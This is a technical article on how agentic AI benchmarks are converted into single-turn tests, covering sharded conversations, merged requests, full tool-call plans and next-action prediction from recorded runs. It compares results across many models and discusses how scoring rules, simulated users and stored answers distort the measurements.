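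They then tested 15 models in three settings, ten times per instruction:

- Whole: the model receives the original instruction in one message.
- Pieces together: the model receives all the shards in one message, as a list.
- Pieces over several turns: a simulated user reveals at most one shard per turn. The model may ask questions or attempt an answer at any point. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the shards run out.

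Spreading the pieces over several turns lowered the models' scores by an average of 39 percent compared with giving the whole instructions at once. The paper also reports a drop from 90 to 65 percent, which is a relative loss of 28 percent. The 39 percent figure averages the percentage loss on each task, so a task with low scores counts as much as any other.

The second setting is the control for wording, since rewriting an instruction as shards may lose a detail or make the wording awkward, and either could lower the score. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a wording effect in search, where rewording a question as shards changes which documents a program finds, even when the meaning stays the same. But when Laban and colleagues put all the shards in one message, the models they tested kept 95.1 percent of the original score, so the wording explains little of the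 loss. This figure is partly a result of selection, because they discarded any instruction for which the control scored less than 80 percent of the original. The comparison is still fair because they measured the conversations on the same selected instructions.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a medical benchmark built from real patients' questions, lacks such a control. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. The follow-up questions differ from the first ones, and the scores may have fallen simply because the follow-ups are harder. A matched comparison would present the same case once as a written summary and once as a patient the model has to question.

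The results for tool calls bear most directly on agentic tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Whole | Pieces together | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 98.5 | 98.4 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4o | 96.1 | 97.1 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4 | 96.0 | 33.3 |

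The five models score within four points of each other when given a complete request, but in conversation the best scores more than twice as high as the worst. An evaluator who saw only the complete-request scores would have no reason to expect this. The models wrote the calls but nothing ran them, so the gap comes from the conversation and not from an environment.

### Lower ability and lower reliability

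A lower average can mean that a model has become less able or that it has become less consistent. Suppose a model's average over ten tasks falls from 90 to 60 percent. It might now solve six tasks every time and the other four never. Or it might still be able to solve nine of them, but manage each only six or seven times in ten. Laban and colleagues separate the two with the scores $S$ from the ten runs of each instruction:

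$$A=P_{90}(S),\qquad U=P_{90}(S)-P_{10}(S)$$

Here $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude, $A$, is roughly the score in a good run, and unreliability, $U$, is the difference between a good run and a bad one. Moving from the whole instruction to the conversation lowered aptitude by 16 percent on average and raised unreliability by 112 percent. Most models could still find the right answer, but their results varied greatly from run to run.

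Turning down the randomness in the models' output did not fix the unreliability in conversation. With both the model and the simulated user at the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 points when it got the whole instruction at once and 29.7 points in conversation. One different word early on can change the user's next message and everything after it.

The models often answered too early, filled in missing details with guesses, and then held on to those guesses. This also happened in a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini when the request was split into only two shards. Repeating all the shards in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6 percent, still below the 90.9 percent it reached when it was given the same list with no earlier conversation.

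The model's own earlier replies could be lowering its scores. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, by replacing each of the model's earlier replies in finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and having the model write its last answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, scores rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in 48.4 percent of a selected set of failed conversations, replacing just one reply turned the failure into a success. Each conversation got about six such attempts, so some of these successes were probably due to luck.

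Newer models still lose accuracy in conversation. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33 percent. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20 percent.

Translation showed no loss even in the original study. GPT-4o scored slightly higher when a document arrived two sentences at a time than when it received the whole text. Each new sentence adds to a translation without changing what is already there, whereas a new condition can make an entire database query wrong.

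### Removing the user and keeping the tools

Two benchmarks remove the user from tasks in which the tools actually run. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends τ-bench with 114 telephone-support tasks in which the customer also has tools. The agent can look up the account and switch on roaming, but only the simulated customer can turn off airplane mode or check the phone's status bar. The agent has to work out what is wrong and talk the customer through the repair.

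In the version without a user, the agent receives a ticket that summarises the problem and states what counts as success, and it controls the phone directly. In the normal version, where the agent has to guide the customer, GPT-4.1 solved 34 percent of the tasks and o4-mini solved 42 percent. Their success rates were 18 and 25 percentage points higher, respectively, when they worked alone.

A third version kept the customer but gave the agent the complete list of actions needed. Both models did better than in the normal version, so working out the repair was also part of the difficulty. The advantage of working alone was 30 to 40 points on short repairs but less than 20 on long ones. When a repair took more than seven actions, agents that had to guide a customer almost always failed, and those working alone often failed too.

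The results in *EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) are less uniform. Its 1,590 tasks combine a short video filmed from the user's point of view with tools for searching and changing a database. For example, a user looking at a wine shelf might want the cheapest sweet wine from the same region as the bottle in view. In the ordinary mode, a simulated user brings up the requirements over several turns. In the static mode, the first message contains all of them, and the agent then works alone with its tools. A task counts as solved if the agent made all the necessary tool calls and left the database in the right state.

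Three of the eight models did better in the static mode, and five did worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 36.2 to 41.6 percent, while Qwen3.6-Plus fell from 24.8 to 8.3 percent and from second place to sixth. Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to the absence of help from the simulated user. That user does part of the planning by bringing up one requirement at a time, and objects when the agent gets something wrong, such as by offering a bitter wine after a request for a sweet one. The scoring is another cause, because an agent that asks the user a question in the static mode fails the task at once.

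Merging a conversation can therefore make a task easier or harder, probably depending on how the pieces of the request relate to each other. In most of the tasks that Laban and colleagues used, every piece changes the same answer, so a model that answers early has to undo its work. In EgoBench, the requirements are closer to a list of errands, and a model that receives them one at a time doesn't have to keep track of the list. The refund conversation has some of both. The account number only allows the work to begin, but the switch from store credit to a refund changes the right action.

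### Whether agents ask for what they need

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) directly measures whether agents ask the right questions. It starts from tasks that an agent could complete alone in nine simulated apps, including versions of Amazon and Spotify, and adds gaps that only the user can fill. In some of the 516 tasks, the instruction is ambiguous, as when the user asks to return "the shirt" after buying several. In others, the request turns out to be impossible, or the agent needs approval before a costly step. Many tasks combine two or three of these problems.

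Because the researchers created each gap, they know which questions the agent has to ask. The simulated user has a short list of questions with their answers, and tells the agent to decide anything else for itself. A program then checks which of the listed questions the agent asked.

Agents asked 100 percent of the necessary questions on the tasks they solved, but only 37 to 40 percent on the tasks they failed. The first figure is close to automatic, since the tasks are designed so that an agent needs the answers to succeed, and the second is more informative. On the failed tasks, more than half of the questions agents did ask were not among the necessary ones. Some agents never noticed that anything was missing, and others noticed but made up the answer.

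GPT-5.5 solved 41.8 percent of the tasks when it had to ask the user questions and 78.1 percent when its prompt contained all the answers from the start, so a merged request would almost double the score on these tasks. With a user who refused to answer, it solved 12.8 percent. The 41.8 percent comes from a slightly stricter measure, which also requires the agent to have asked every necessary question. This should make little difference, because agents that solved a task had nearly always asked them all.

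Even that comparison includes some leakage. In one task, the user wants an email forwarded to an address that doesn't exist. The list of answers contains both this fact and the correct address, so an agent that receives the list in advance can avoid the error.

### Errors made by the simulated user

In all of these conversations, a language model played the user, and that model makes mistakes. If it withholds a detail or asks for the wrong thing, the agent may fail because of that mistake, and the conversation will look harder than it is. A merged request involves no simulated user, so part of the measured gap could come from the simulator's mistakes.

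Several researchers checked for this by reading conversations. Laban and colleagues found errors that hurt the tested model in fewer than 2 percent of those they inspected, far too few to explain a loss of 39 percent. In AppWorld-UL, 4 of 312 replies were wrong. Rates were higher in customer service, where Barres and colleagues found errors that made the task impossible in 13 percent of airline conversations, 12 percent of retail and 6 percent of telephone support. Their comparison with and without a user was on telephone support, so such errors could explain at most about 6 of the 18 or 25 points. That estimate is based on three bad conversations out of 50.

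The choice of simulator can matter more than these counts suggest. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family and changed only the model that played the user. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 percent across seven simulators. It was about 50 percentage points lower when the simulated user strayed from the goal or gave up too soon.

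The most common fault was that simulated users volunteered information before the agent asked for it, despite an instruction to wait. One opened the conversation with a name and phone number. This partly merges the conversation into one request, so the agent has less to find out. When it happened, agents made about one fewer tool call in successful runs. Their success rate barely changed, so the final score doesn't show that the test was different.

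Comparisons with real people suggest that simulated users often make the conversation too easy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated users. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer than it did with people. People wrote much shorter messages, gave fewer details at once and complained more than the simulated users did. However, they were paid volunteers acting out a script, and some of the failures may have been their own mistakes.

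*Lost in Simulation* gives reason to doubt that simulator error always pushes the score in the same direction. In its test of 18 retail tasks, GPT-4o scored higher with simulated users than with people in the United States on moderately difficult tasks, but lower on the hardest ones. On tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8 percent of the human users. The researchers had picked these tasks because of the simulated failures, so some improvement was likely with any new set of users.

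Simulator mistakes can account for a few points of the gap between a conversation and a merged request, and overly helpful simulators may hide an even larger part of it. To estimate the gap for a particular agent, an evaluator can run the conversations with two or three different simulators and have people play the user in a small sample of the tasks.

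## Asking for a full plan or list of tool calls without running it

The third conversion describes the tools in the prompt but doesn't run them, whereas a merged request removes only the conversation with the user. The prompt contains the request and a list of functions with their arguments, and the model writes every call it would make, in order, in a single answer. The evaluator doesn't need an environment or harness to run the calls, but does need a way to score the list.

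In this format, the refund task starts from the customer's merged request. The last column shows the information the model lacks when it writes each call.

| Step | Call written in advance | Missing value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `list_charges(customer="C-204")` | None |
| 2 | `read_policy(topic="refunds")` | None |
| 3 | `check_eligibility(charge=?)` | The identifier of the extra charge, which is in the shop's records |
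| 4 | `issue_refund(charge=?, amount=48.00)` | The same identifier |
| 5 | `send_confirmation(customer="C-204", refund=?)` | The refund number, which does not exist until step 4 runs |

The evaluator could supply the identifier by adding the list of charges to the prompt, as in the state-in-context conversion, but couldn't supply the refund number this way.

Some designers solve this by letting a call refer to an earlier result. In *m&m's* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of tasks with images, text and audio, `<node-0>.text` stands for the text that the first tool will return. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model describe the value in words, such as "the refund number returned by step 4".

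A fixed list of calls can use a placeholder for a value that an earlier call will return, but it can't choose the next call based on that value. It goes on to the refund even if the third step returns "payment pending". Sun and colleagues ask the model for one linear sequence and tell it to assume that every tool works and that the task can be solved, so it never has to plan for a pending payment.

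A scoring method for the refund task should accept a plan that checks the policy before listing the charges, since that order works just as well as the original. It should reject a plan that has all five calls in the original order but includes a made-up refund number, RF-1001, since that would give the customer a false reference.

### Matching calls to a stored answer

The best-known example of call matching is the single-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The model receives a request and one or more function descriptions and writes one or more calls. A program parses each call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function's name from the names, types and values of its arguments. It then compares this tree with the tree of a stored correct call. Some requests, such as one for the weather in three cities, require several calls at once. These suit the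 format well because no call depends on another's result.

The comparison can reject calls that would have worked. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) examined the rejected calls on five datasets and found five recurring causes. The BFCL checker was sensitive to the order of list items even when order didn't matter. It required arguments that the model could have left at their default values, and rejected equivalent text, such as a date in another format. It also couldn't compare arguments with several levels of nesting and misread some lists of lists.

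Agarwal and colleagues then wrote a more tolerant checker and scored the same answers from GPT-5.3-chat with both. The score rose only from 84.1 to 86.7 percent on BFCL's own single-turn tasks, but from 35.1 to 85.8 percent over all five datasets, and from 0 to 53.2 percent on one of them, ConFETTI. The original checker works reasonably well on the data it was built for, but using it on other converted tasks could make a capable model look incapable. The tolerant checker could accept wrong answers, because it passes longer text values that are sufficiently similar to the stored ones, and similar text can still name the wrong thing.

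Stored answers can also be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues had to correct 27 percent of the entries in ConFETTI. Even a call that matches a correct answer might fail in use, because the comparison doesn't check whether a payment has settled or a service is available.

Some errors are obvious enough for any checker to catch. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) tested three models, each trained on a different dataset, on 200 BFCL tasks that require several calls. Between 5.5 and 36 percent of the answers had the wrong number of calls, usually too few. On other tasks, where the models should have called nothing, they sometimes picked a function that only sounded relevant. For example, one model called `lawsuit_search` when asked about traffic laws in Texas.

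### How the Berkeley leaderboard changed

BFCL's third version, from September 2024, added tests in which the calls run. These tests are conversations over several turns in simulated environments, such as a file system or a stock-trading account. A program runs the calls and checks the resulting state, so a model can recover from a failed call and still pass.

An example from the third version shows why its designers couldn't match a list written in advance. A user asks to buy 150 shares at the current market price. The model has to look up the price, 457.23, before placing the order, so a model that writes both calls at once has to guess the price.

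Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind the leaderboard, announced the fourth version in July 2025. This version adds multi-step web searches, tasks that require storing and retrieving information, and tests of how sensitive the model is to changes in format. Evaluators were still using it in mid-2026. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* describes it as a test of the building blocks of agents. *UniACE* (2026) also applies the leaderboard's matching rules, but uses a language model instead of the syntax-tree program to do the comparison.

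Syntax-tree matching is still used for single calls. Salesforce, which worked with Berkeley on an audio version of the benchmark, describes the method as the gold standard for calls made without examples. But *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil et al., 2025) reports that the best models already excel at single-turn calls, while memory, decisions that depend on changing circumstances, and reasoning over many steps remain open challenges. A BFCL score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which part of the benchmark it comes from.

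### Comparing a whole plan with a reference

When a plan has several dependent steps, the evaluator can compare it with a reference plan. The loosest method checks only which tools appear. Ma and colleagues use an F1 score, which for a single plan is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,|P\cap R|}{|P|+|R|}$$

where $P$ is the set of tools in the model's plan and $R$ is the set in the reference. A refund plan that leaves out the eligibility check has four of the five tools and scores 8/9, or 0.89. The plan with the invented refund number scores a perfect 1, as would the correct five calls in reverse order.

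Stricter rules also compare the order of the tools, the argument names and finally the argument values. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, about 70 percent of GPT-4's plans had the right tools in the right order, with the right argument names. The share fell to about 15 percent when the values also had to match exactly, and to just over 40 percent when text values only had to imply the stored text. Many arguments were free text, such as a description of an image to generate, so exact matching rejected a lot of reasonable wording.

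Under the strict rule, the policy-first refund plan also fails. Ma and colleagues generated alternative plans by replacing tools with others that could do the same job. Counting these plans as correct raised the models' scores by up to about 5 percentage points. The gain may be small only because the tasks used at most three tools, which left little room for alternatives.

A plan can also run without errors and still be wrong, for example by producing a valid image of the wrong thing. Ma and colleagues found that almost 98 percent of GPT-4's plans ran to the end, but when people examined the results for 85 tasks, they judged only about 70 percent correct.

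Multiple choice is another way to handle the variety of possible answers. *MMAU* (Yin, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses 3,220 fixed prompts to avoid the work of setting up environments and the instability of interactive tests. It covers tool use, data science, programming contests and mathematics, and some of its programming tasks still involve running the model's code. In the planning test, the model chooses among several possible sequences of tool calls. The correct option comes from a conversation in which human annotators recorded real calls and their results.

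This format tests whether a model recognises which steps depend on each other, which is a different skill from writing the calls. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the correct tool calls 66.6 percent of the time when given the correct conversation so far, but chose the right sequence only 28.6 percent of the time. Mixtral-8x22B, which did not support tool calls, chose the right sequence 72.5 percent of the time, slightly more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. An evaluator who used only the planning test could have recommended Mixtral for tool-calling work it could not do. Yin and colleagues consider interactive evaluation necessary and offer their benchmark as a complement to it.

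### Planning all at once or step by step

Ma and colleagues found that models planned better when they wrote the complete plan at once than when they saw each result before choosing the next step. They tested ten models on 882 tasks, asking for either the complete plan or one step at a time. They also varied the feedback, which could report that the software couldn't read the output, that a call broke a rule, or what happened when the call ran. Models that wrote a complete plan received feedback after the whole plan and could then revise it.

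All ten models chose tools better when they wrote the whole plan at once than when they worked step by step. GPT-3.5 gained the most, at 21.8 points. When GPT-4 received the results of running its calls, it chose the right tools in the right order on 71.4 percent of tasks if it wrote complete plans and 51.9 percent if it worked step by step.

The main reason was that models working step by step stopped too early. They often ended the task after a message that a call had succeeded, with part of the request unfinished. A clearer instruction about when to stop might have prevented some of these failures, so part of the difference could be a harness effect.

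The tasks also suited complete plans. Ma and colleagues built each one from a fixed chain of up to three tools, in which every tool's output had the right type for the next. The result of one call never changed which tool should follow, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that other tasks need plans that adapt. The advantage of complete plans was smaller for the more capable models, all of which date from 2024 or earlier. The result shows that some multi-step tasks lose little when a model plans them in advance, but it doesn't extend to tasks like the refund, where a pending payment changes what to do next.

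Feedback mostly helped models write plans that would run. The share of Llama-2-13B's plans that were executable rose by about 33 percentage points when it received execution results, but its choice of tools became slightly worse. An error message shows which call is faulty but not whether that call belonged in the plan, and some models responded by replacing correct tools.

### Letting a model judge the plan

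A language model acting as a judge can accept different routes to the same goal. Sun and colleagues use Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. It receives the task, the tools, the model's plan and one reference plan, and looks for six kinds of error: misunderstanding the goal, leaving out part of the task, breaking a constraint, faulty logic, misusing a tool, and inventing facts or tools. A plan counts as correct only if the judge finds none of them. Sun and colleagues instruct the judge that a departure from the reference is not an error in itself, so the policy-first refund plan should pass.

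Sun and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human ones on 720 answers. The two agreed 92.2 percent of the time when the judge had the reference and 80.8 percent when it did not. Among answers that people considered correct, the judge accepted 98.1 percent of those that followed the reference and 92.6 percent of the 54 that took another route. The second group is small, but the gap suggests that the judge still slightly favours the expected path.

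The judge also passed wrong answers. According to the human annotators, these made up about one in ten of the answers it passed with a reference plan and about one in five without one. Scores from a judge that has no reference plans are therefore likely to be too high.

Even the human verdicts don't establish that a plan would work. For tasks from four of the six sources, Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the request harder, invent extra tools and write simulated results. People then checked the tasks for consistency. The judge's agreement with people therefore shows only how well it recognises a plan that looks workable.

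### Full plans and next steps compared

*Agent Planning Benchmark* contains 4,209 cases from 22 domains. In 1,109 of them, the model writes a full plan, and in 900 it continues a recorded run by one, two or three steps. The rest test how the model handles irrelevant tools, broken tools and unsolvable tasks. To make the full-plan tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the original requests to include details that had come up only during the run, so these tasks also use the second conversion, merging.

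All 12 models did worse on full plans than on next steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of them. The two sets contain different tasks, so Sun and colleagues also compared the formats on the same 300 tasks, asking for only one next step. The last two columns show this comparison.

| Model | Full plan, all cases | Next steps, all cases | Full plan, same 300 tasks | One next step, same 300 tasks |
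|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5 | 77.4 | 80.0 | 87.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3 | 80.1 | 81.0 | 86.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1 | 77.3 | 72.3 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 66.6 | 47.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 19.5 | 57.6 | 27.7 | 73.7 |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 8.4 | 38.8 | 11.7 | 60.3 |

On the 300 shared tasks, full plans scored an average of 33.9 percentage points lower across the 12 models (95 percent confidence interval 23.1 to 44.7). The gap was 5 to 7 points for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 but about 46 for GPT-4o. The two formats ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But both sets of scores come from converted tasks, so we can't tell from this correlation how either would compare with scores from actual runs.

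The gap also doesn't isolate the value of seeing results, because a full plan averages about 12 steps and one serious mistake makes it wrong, while the other format asks for a single step. Some models did much worse on longer plans. GPT-4o's full plans were correct for 36.1 percent of tasks with up to five steps but only 3.9 percent of those with more than 20, while GPT-5's were correct for 77.8 and 75.0 percent.

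The marking rules differ as well. For next steps, the judge treats any vague argument or potential risk as an error, whereas a full plan may describe values that the model doesn't have yet. This may be why GPT-5 scored lower on the next three steps (67.3 percent) than on complete plans. The stricter rules lower the next-step scores, so they can't explain the cases where full plans scored worse.

### Irrelevant tools and impossible tasks

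Real agents often have more tools than a task requires. Sun and colleagues added two to ten plausible but useless tools to 150 full-plan tasks and 150 next-step tasks. GPT-5's score fell by 22.0 points on full plans and 6.7 on next steps, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 12.3 and 0.9. A model that writes a dozen calls at once has more chances to pick a useless tool, and it sees no results that might reveal the mistake.

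The scoring rule exaggerates the damage, however. The judge must fail any plan that uses one of the added tools, even if the call would do no harm. In one case, GPT-5 had to plan how to find where clownfish had appeared outside their native range. Its plan was correct without the added tools, but when they were available, it included an unnecessary lookup of the species' classification and scored zero. In a real run, that lookup might only have added a little time.

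GPT-5 used the added tools 115 times in its 750 full plans, more often than any other model. Even if each use had spoiled a different, otherwise correct plan, that would account for only about 15 of the 22 points, so the extra tools must also have made its planning worse in other ways.

In the 400 unsolvable tasks, the right response was to refuse or ask for the missing information. GPT-5 did so in 75 percent of the tasks where a necessary tool was missing, compared with 16 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the request depended on private information, such as an email address mentioned in a phone call, GPT-5 did so in only 40 percent. Some models instead put a placeholder in the plan, which makes sense for a refund number that a tool will return later, but not for an email address that no tool can provide.

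A small change to the prompt can also change plan scores a lot. On a sample of full-plan tasks, InternVL3.5-241B's score rose from 22.0 to 51.3 percent when it reviewed its own plan against the list of six error types, but only to 28.7 percent when it was asked more generally to look for mistakes. The same list lowered its next-step score from 79.3 to 72.0 percent, because models sometimes "corrected" a valid step by skipping necessary work. An evaluator who adds a review stage should therefore report it as part of the conversion.

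### Whether better plans lead to better runs

Sun and colleagues also tested whether improving a plan improves the run that follows. They used 200 tasks from τ²-bench and 200 from ToolSandbox, another benchmark in which tools change a simulated environment. Three models ran each task without a plan, with their own first plan, and with a revised version of that plan.

For the revision, Gemini 3 Pro compared the first plan with a hidden reference and described what was wrong, but it was not allowed to reveal the correct actions or arguments. The tested model then rewrote its plan once. ToolSandbox scores are percentages that measure similarity to the expected run, and τ²-bench scores are average rewards from 0 to 1.

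| Benchmark and model | Correct plans before and after revision (%) | Run without a plan | Run with first plan | Run with revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, GPT-4o | 61.5 → 84.5 | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 |
| ToolSandbox, Qwen3-VL-235B | 75.5 → 88.0 | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 |
| ToolSandbox, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.5 → 92.0 | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | 35.0 → 65.5 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
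| τ²-bench, Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5 → 62.5 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0 → 83.5 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The revised plans led to better runs in all six cases, so the faults the judge found had some effect on what happened in the environment. But the judge had seen the reference, and even a general description of an error can point towards the answer. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of better planning from that of such hints.

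The plan scores also changed much more than the run results. On τ²-bench, the share of correct plans rose by 30 to 40 percentage points, while the average reward rose by only 0.03 to 0.07. Before revision, GPT-4o had a correct plan for 35 percent of these tasks but earned an average reward of 0.56 when it ran them. An agent can depart from a bad plan once it sees the results, or fail while following a good one.

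These results don't establish that plan scores predict agentic scores across models. On both benchmarks, the first-plan scores ranked the three models in the same order as their runs without a plan. This is encouraging, but three models can easily fall into the same order by chance. The size of the differences was less consistent. On ToolSandbox, Qwen3-VL-235B's share of correct first plans was 14 points higher than GPT-4o's, yet the two did almost equally well when they carried out those plans. A proper matched comparison would score plans from the other nine models on these 400 tasks and run each model on the same tasks without a plan.

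## Asking for the next action from a recorded history

The fourth conversion, the next-action test, shows the model the results of earlier actions, which a model that plans every call in advance never sees. These results come from a recording of someone else's completed run, usually a person's. The evaluator cuts the recording before each action and turns each cut into a separate prompt with the task, the history up to that point and the latest observation. The model answers with one action, and a program compares it with the recorded one without carrying it out.

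The refund run gives six prompts.

| Prompt | Results already in the history | Recorded next action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | `list_charges(customer="C-204")` |
| 2 | The three charges | `read_policy(topic="refunds")` |
| 3 | The charges and the policy | `check_eligibility(charge="ch_82")` |
| 4 | The above and "eligible" | `issue_refund(charge="ch_82", amount=48.00)` |
| 5 | The above and the number RF-5519 | `send_confirmation(customer="C-204", refund="RF-5519")` |
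| 6 | The above and "message sent" | A closing line without a tool call |

The history already contains the refund number when the model needs it, whereas a full plan can only use a placeholder. The model can also respond to details in the history, such as a payment that is still pending.

Evaluators summarise the matches in two ways:

$$S_{\text{step}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_j}\sum_{t=1}^{T_j}m_{jt},\qquad S_{\text{task}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\prod_{t=1}^{T_j}m_{jt}$$

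Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $T_j$ is the number of actions in task $j$, and $m_{jt}$ is 1 if the model's action matches the recorded one and 0 otherwise. The step score is the average share of actions matched. The task score counts only the tasks in which every action matched. A model that matches five of the six refund actions gets a step score of 0.83 and a task score of 0.

### Mind2Web and AndroidControl

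Researchers have used this format mostly for agents that operate a graphical user interface (GUI), the buttons, menus and text fields of ordinary software. The agent sees screenshots or the code of a web page and responds with actions such as clicking or typing text. With stored screenshots, an evaluator can test a model on hundreds of apps or websites without running any of them.

Mind2Web (2023) has 2,350 tasks on 137 websites, with an average of 7.3 actions per task. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) explains that at each step the model has to pick an element of the page, such as a button, and an operation on it, such as clicking or typing a date. The step succeeds only if both are correct. Separate test sets cover new tasks on websites from the training data, new websites, and new subject areas.

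AndroidControl (2024) has 15,283 tasks in 833 phone apps, with an average of 5.5 steps per task. Its high-level instructions state the goal of a whole task, while its low-level instructions describe the next step, such as clicking the confirm button. Low-level instructions are a strong form of oracle leakage because they tell the model what to do and leave it to decide only where to do it. GPT-5 matched 61.3 percent of the recorded actions with high-level instructions and 86.2 percent with low-level ones.

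These two figures come from Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, who used a cleaned version of the dataset. They found errors in the action types or screen positions of roughly 20 percent of the original examples, so an agent that always acted correctly would have scored only about 80 percent. To clean the dataset, they used a language model to discard steps in which the recorded action did not fit its low-level instruction, which reduced a sample of 500 steps to 398.

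The matching rule also affects the score. Some evaluators accept any click within a fixed distance of the recorded one. Yang and colleagues object that screen elements vary greatly in size, so a click at the same distance can land inside a large banner or on the wrong button in a crowded menu. They instead find the element nearest the model's click and check whether it is the recorded one.

Recordings can also reveal the action a model is asked to predict. *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) recorded people using desktop computers and paired each click with a screenshot. At the moment of the click, the mouse pointer is already on the right button, so a model only has to look for the pointer. *OPENCUA* therefore used a frame from before the pointer started moving.

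### Several right actions and one recorded answer

A model that reads the refund policy before listing the charges fails the first prompt. Even if it matches everything else, its task score is 0, although in a real run the customer would get the refund.

Yang and colleagues describe this fault formally. Let $s$ be a situation, meaning the instruction, the history and the current screen. $A^*(s)$ is the set of all actions that would correctly advance the task, and $\tilde a(s)$ is the one in the recording. If $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the model chooses action $a$, then the expected share of matched actions is

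$$M=\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\pi(\tilde a(s)\mid s)\right]$$

and the share of valid actions that get no credit is

$$\eta=\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\pi\big(A^*(s)\setminus\{\tilde a(s)\}\mid s\big)\right]$$

where both averages are over the recorded situations. The model acts correctly with probability $M+\eta$, but the test measures only $M$. A match is good evidence that an action was right, provided the label is correct, while a mismatch can mean either a mistake or a different route.

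Their numerical example compares two models on one decision with three possible actions. In the refund task, these might be listing the charges (the recorded action), reading the policy (also valid), and issuing a refund straight away (wrong).

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the recorded action | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Probability of the other valid action | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Probability of the wrong action | 0.1 | 0.5 |
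| Next-action score | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| True success rate | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The second model scores twice as high on the test but succeeds far less often, so the test reverses their ranking. This is a more serious error than scoring every model too low. If $\eta$ were the same for both models, the test would still rank them correctly.

Training can produce this reversal because developers train models on the same kind of recordings they test them on. A model rewarded only for the recorded action may pick up the habits of the people in the recordings and lose other ways of doing the task. Its score then rises even if it has become less capable.

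One remedy is to accept more than one answer. Wang and colleagues built AgentNetBench from their desktop recordings as a quicker approximation of tests on a running desktop, such as OSWorld, and listed several correct actions for each step. For the first refund prompt, such a list would contain both the charges and the policy. In the example from Yang and colleagues, it would give the true success rates, 0.9 and 0.5, as scores. However, the list's writers have to think of every valid action, and any they miss still counts as a mistake. The Agent Planning Benchmark doesn't need such a list because its judge can accept sound steps that differ from the reference, but the judge also makes errors.

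*WebCanvas* (2024) deals with the same problem by checking what state the website has reached at certain points in a task, whatever actions led there. The agent could then take either route. But this requires running the agent on a live website, so it is no longer a single-turn test.

### Always back on the recorded path

A longer list of accepted actions doesn't help with the second fault. Suppose the model answers the third refund prompt by checking `ch_90`, a $12.50 charge unrelated to the complaint. In a real run, the shop's system would reply that the charge does not qualify, and the model might then check `ch_82`, or it might tell the customer that they aren't entitled to a refund. The test can't distinguish these outcomes, because it marks the third answer wrong and then shows the correct check in the fourth prompt as if the model had made it.

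Each error therefore costs exactly one step. The model never has to live with the consequences and never gets credit for a repair. In real runs, both matter a great deal, as a simple calculation shows. Let $p$ be the chance of a correct action at each step, $T$ the number of steps, and $r$ the share of errors that the agent repairs. If the steps are independent and any unrepaired error ruins the task, the success rate is

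$$P=\big[1-(1-p)(1-r)\big]^T$$

Without repairs, this is $p^T$. An agent that is right on 95 percent of steps completes a 20-step task with probability $0.95^{20}$, or 36 percent. If it repairs 80 percent of its errors, 1 step in 100 ends in a lasting error and the success rate rises to $0.99^{20}$, or 82 percent, although the step score is still 95 percent.

The ranking can also change. An agent that gets only 90 percent of steps right but repairs 95 percent of its errors succeeds in 90 percent of the runs, more than either of the other two, despite its lower step score.

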